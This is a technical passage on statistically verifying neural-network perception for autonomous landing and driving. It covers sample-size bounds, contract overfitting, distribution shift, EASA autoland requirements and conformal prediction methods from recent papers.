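Confirming with 99.9% confidence that the violation rate is at most one in 100,000 would take about 690,000 fresh, independent images without a violation. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the chance of seeing no violation in N images would be 0.99999 to the power N, which falls to 0.1% at about N = 690,000. If the test found one violation, the engineers would need about 920,000 images in total.

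Hoeffding's inequality, which the lane-keeping and landing studies used for their margins, is impractical here. A margin of one in 100,000 would require about 35 billion images, because the inequality doesn't account for how little a rate near zero varies between samples.

Testing whole landings would be better than testing separate images. If 1% of landings contained a violation, the chance of flying 688 landings without one would be just under 0.1%. Those landings would produce about 690,000 images, so the test would use the same amount of data, but only the landings would have to be independent of one another. Errors within a landing could cluster in any way, and the images would show the states the controller actually visits.

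### Data that shaped the contract

Hoeffding's inequality applies only if engineers fix the contract before they draw the test images, but the landing study's routine fits and scores the contract on the same samples. Li and colleagues describe no separate test set for this step. Quantile regression makes a good score on those samples almost automatic, however the network performs on other images.

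The size of the problem depends on how flexible the fitted functions are. A valid margin has to cover every contract that the routine might have returned, much as the joint margin for lane keeping had to cover every grid cell. For K possible contracts, n samples and an allowed failure probability δ, it is

√(ln(K/δ) / 2n)

If the centre and radius together had ten coefficients of three digits each, there would be 10³⁰ possible contracts. With 40,000 samples and δ = 0.1%, the margin would grow from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. The measured 92.4% would then support a lower bound of only 89.3% on the true rate, just short of the 90% target. With thousands of coefficients, the margin could become too wide for the bound to be useful.

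Repeatedly discarding conditions can add a second bias. Suppose there are 100 patches of lighting conditions with 345 samples each, and the true conformance rate is exactly 90% in all of them. The measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If engineers discard the 50 patches with the lowest measured rates and score the rest on the same samples, the measured rate rises to about 91.3%, although the true rate is still 90%.

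The printed algorithm avoids most of this bias by drawing new samples after each round. The 12 rounds in the landing study produced at most 13 contracts, and a margin that held for all of them at once would be only slightly wider, at 1.09 points instead of 0.93. But a separate convergence experiment reused one set of samples throughout, so selection could explain part of the rise in its measured rate. Most of the rise is probably real, because conditions such as glare do make the network fail.

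The remedy is to keep a final set of images unused until the contract and the conditions are settled. Another 40,000 images would restore the 0.93-point margin. If the engineers are disappointed by the result and fit the contract again, they need new test images, unless they divided δ among the planned attempts from the start.

### States the controller actually visits

Even a valid error rate applies only to the distribution the samples came from. The lane-keeping studies sampled uniformly from offsets up to 1.2 metres and headings up to 15°, but a car that drives well spends most of its time near the centre of those ranges.

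There is a simple bound on how much this can matter. Let p be the probability density of states and environments in the test, and p′ the density in real use. Let κ be the largest value of p′/p. Each combination that produces a violation is at most κ times as common in use as in the test, so adding them up gives

violation rate in use ≤ κ × violation rate in the test

If a car's states are spread evenly within 10 centimetres and 1° of the centre, they occupy 1/180 of the sampled area, so κ is 180. A violation rate of 0.1% in the uniform test could then be as high as 18% on the road. To bound the road rate at one in 100,000, the test would need about 124 million images with no violations. For the fitted landing contract, which 7.6% of the samples violated, the bound is useless once κ exceeds about 13, because it is then above 100%. An aircraft that stays within one of 100 equally sampled ranges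 of lighting conditions has a κ of at least 100.

These are worst cases. The shift can also help, as it did for the landing contract on simulated flights, but it would hurt the strict lane-keeping contract, which has some of its worst cells around the lane centre.

Engineers can keep κ small by drawing half of the test images from simulated drives and half uniformly. Then κ is at most 2 for drives like the simulated ones, and the test still includes unusual states. This doesn't help with conditions that are missing from the test. For example, κ is infinite if the car can reach a heading of 16° but the test images only cover headings up to 15°, or if the car drives in snow but the simulator never produces it.

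### Counting unsafe runs

Another way to bound the failure rate is to ignore the contract and count the runs that end badly. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n safe runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. This limit is 9.5% for the 30 safe landings and 13.9% for the 20 safe drone flights. Both limits apply only to the accepted conditions in the simulator.

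Civil aviation standards are far stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) sets out what automatic landing systems must achieve. For instance, the aircraft should not touch down less than 60 metres beyond the start of the runway, or with its outer landing gear more than 21 metres from the centre line of a runway 45 metres wide. The acceptable probability of breaking each of these limits is one in a million on average, and one in 100,000 when one variable, such as the aircraft's weight, has its worst value and the others vary normally. The acceptable probabilities are ten times lower for a bank so steep that a wing tip, engine or propeller hits the ground before the wheels.

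After 30 safe landings, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, which is 95,000 times the average limit of one in a million. The comparison is loose because an aircraft that leaves the study's safe region has to abandon its approach and may not touch down in the wrong place. Showing by counting alone that the rate is no more than one in a million, at the same confidence, would take about three million landings without a failure. At just under four minutes each, that is about 22 years of simulated flight. Many computers could run the simulations in parallel, but the result would apply to real landings only to the extent that the simulator's images match what a real camera would see.

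EASA also lets manufacturers simulate landings instead of flying millions of real ones. They vary wind, turbulence, weight and other factors in the simulation as expected in operation, then check the simulation against flight tests, typically about 100 landings. Those 100 landings alone could rule out only failure rates above 3%, so most of the argument depends on the simulation.

That is reasonable for landing by radio beam, because the rules state how accurate the guidance signals from the ground must be and provide models of their errors for the simulation. Together these serve as something like a perception contract for the beam, but the rules have no equivalent for a camera. Their list of variables leaves out glare and the angle of the sun, and they mention visibility only in a fog model for simulator tests of head-up displays.

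A perception contract does not reduce testing if engineers have to establish conformance by counting violations. At a thousand images per landing, using the union bound to guarantee at most one failure in a million landings requires a violation rate of at most one in a billion images. Showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion images without a violation, or three million landings. The contract does give earlier warning, because violations are much more common than failures and engineers can find and study them long before an aircraft gets into trouble.

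### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to bound the next one, without assuming that errors follow a particular distribution. Suppose engineers know the largest perception error in each of 19 runs and want to bound the largest error in a new run. If the 20 runs are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the new run's largest error is equally likely to take any rank among the 20. It has at most a one in 20 chance of exceeding all the others, so the largest of the 19 known errors is a 95% bound.

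With N past errors and an allowed failure probability α, the bound is the k-th smallest error, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If k is greater than N, the method returns no finite bound.

The images within one run aren't exchangeable, because the state at each step depends on the step before. A common workaround is to compute a separate bound for each time step and add up the failure probabilities. For the bounds to hold throughout 99% of 1,000-step runs, each step's bound may fail in only one of 100,000 runs, so the method needs 99,999 runs before it gives any finite bound. Scoring each run by its largest error reduces this to 99 runs and requires no assumption about how errors cluster within a run.

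The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of past runs, so an unlucky set can give a bound that is too small. If the bound is the largest error in 99 runs, there is a 37% chance that fewer than 99% of future runs will stay within it. With 688 runs, the chance falls to 0.1%, by the same calculation as for 688 conforming landings.

#### A guarantee for each control update

In *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a simulated one-tenth-scale car. A neural network estimates the car's position from 64 laser distance measurements with random noise. They derived an error bound at each point of a grid of states, took the largest, and added a margin for the states in between. This margin depends on how fast the sensor readings and the network's output can change, which they estimated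 by sampling. They then gave the bound to a measurement-robust controller.

The guarantee covers one interval between control updates. Over m intervals, it falls to (1 − α)^m if the noise in each interval is independent of the noise in the others. Yang and colleagues chose α = 25% and tested runs of 30 seconds. Even with one update per second, the guaranteed chance of a safe run would be 0.75^30, or 0.018%. Their published settings imply an update about every 7 milliseconds, or more than 4,000 per run, so the guaranteed chance is practically zero.

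They point out that a smaller α can give any desired guarantee for the whole run. But with these settings, a 95% guarantee would take about 83,000 measurements at every grid point, and they had 12,500 in total.

In simulation, the car stayed safe in 93 of 100 runs when its controller had a margin for perception error, and in 16 of 100 when it had none. The margin clearly helps, but at a 95% confidence level the failure rate with it could still be as high as 13%.

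#### A guarantee for the whole run

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, bound the errors over a whole run. They test their method on the mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from an image, and the controller receives the true speed. To imitate poor conditions, they blur the images, having trained the network on unblurred ones.

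The errors were much larger at some positions than at others, so a single bound for the whole hill would have been needlessly wide. Waite and colleagues divided the hill into regions and recorded the largest error from each run in each region. With seven regions and a 95% target, each region's bound may fail in 0.05/7, or about 0.7%, of runs. They used 500 simulated runs to choose the regions and another 1,500 to set the bounds. If all 1,500 runs pass through a region, its bound is the 1,491st smallest of the recorded errors, which leaves out the nine largest.

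They then compute the reachable set under these bounds, as in the landing study. With at least 95% probability, a new run stays inside this set for all 90 steps. At its widest, the set covered 0.115 units of a track 1.8 units long. It covered 0.225 units with an earlier method, whose bounds vary with time instead of position, and 0.939 units with one bound for the whole track. The computation takes about five times as long as it does for the time-based bounds.

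Another 2,000 runs served only for testing. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, which extends the method, reports that between 94.7% and 96.1% of these runs stayed within the error bounds, depending on the number of regions. That matches the 95% target, since chance moves such a figure by about half a point. The paper also tests a model racing car with laser sensing on five-second runs through a corner, and 96.6% to 97.7% of those test runs stayed within the bounds. With five or more regions, the analysis proved that a car that stays within the bounds keeps at least 20 centimetres from the walls.

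A per-image conformance rate cannot provide these guarantees. They are still modest, since a 95% guarantee allows one run in 20 to leave the reachable set.

#### When runs are not exchangeable

The guarantee holds even if a dirty lens spoils every image in a run, as long as dirty lenses are as common in the past runs as they will be in future ones. It fails if future runs take place under different conditions, for instance if engineers collected all the past runs on one clear day. Changing the controller also breaks the guarantee, because the vehicle then visits different states. Waite and colleagues assume that the same controller produced every run, and they leave the step from simulation to real vehicles to future work. *Perceive with Confidence* describes a conformal method for robot navigation designed to remain valid when the visited states change.

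Even with exchangeable runs, a guarantee that holds on average can fail in particular conditions. If 5% of runs take place in fog, a 95% guarantee can hold even if every run in fog breaks the bound. EASA's rule about holding one variable at its worst value addresses the same problem, and engineers could copy it by setting a separate bound for fog.

#### Applying it to the landing contract

The fitted landing contract could also carry a guarantee for whole landings. Engineers would fix the centre and radius first, then simulate 999 new landings. For each landing, they would record the factor by which the radius must be multiplied to contain every estimate. If they enlarged the contract by the 990th smallest of these factors, the next landing would conform throughout with at least 99% probability. If the reachable set under the enlarged contract still lay inside the safe region, at least 99%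 of landings like the simulated ones would be safe.

This works because the landing controller never uses the contract, so enlarging it doesn't change how the aircraft flies. But the enlarged contract might well fail the safety check, since it would include errors that the original left out. The engineers would then have to discard more lighting conditions and simulate new landings in those that remain. A finite bound with a failure probability of one in a million would require at least 999,999 landings.
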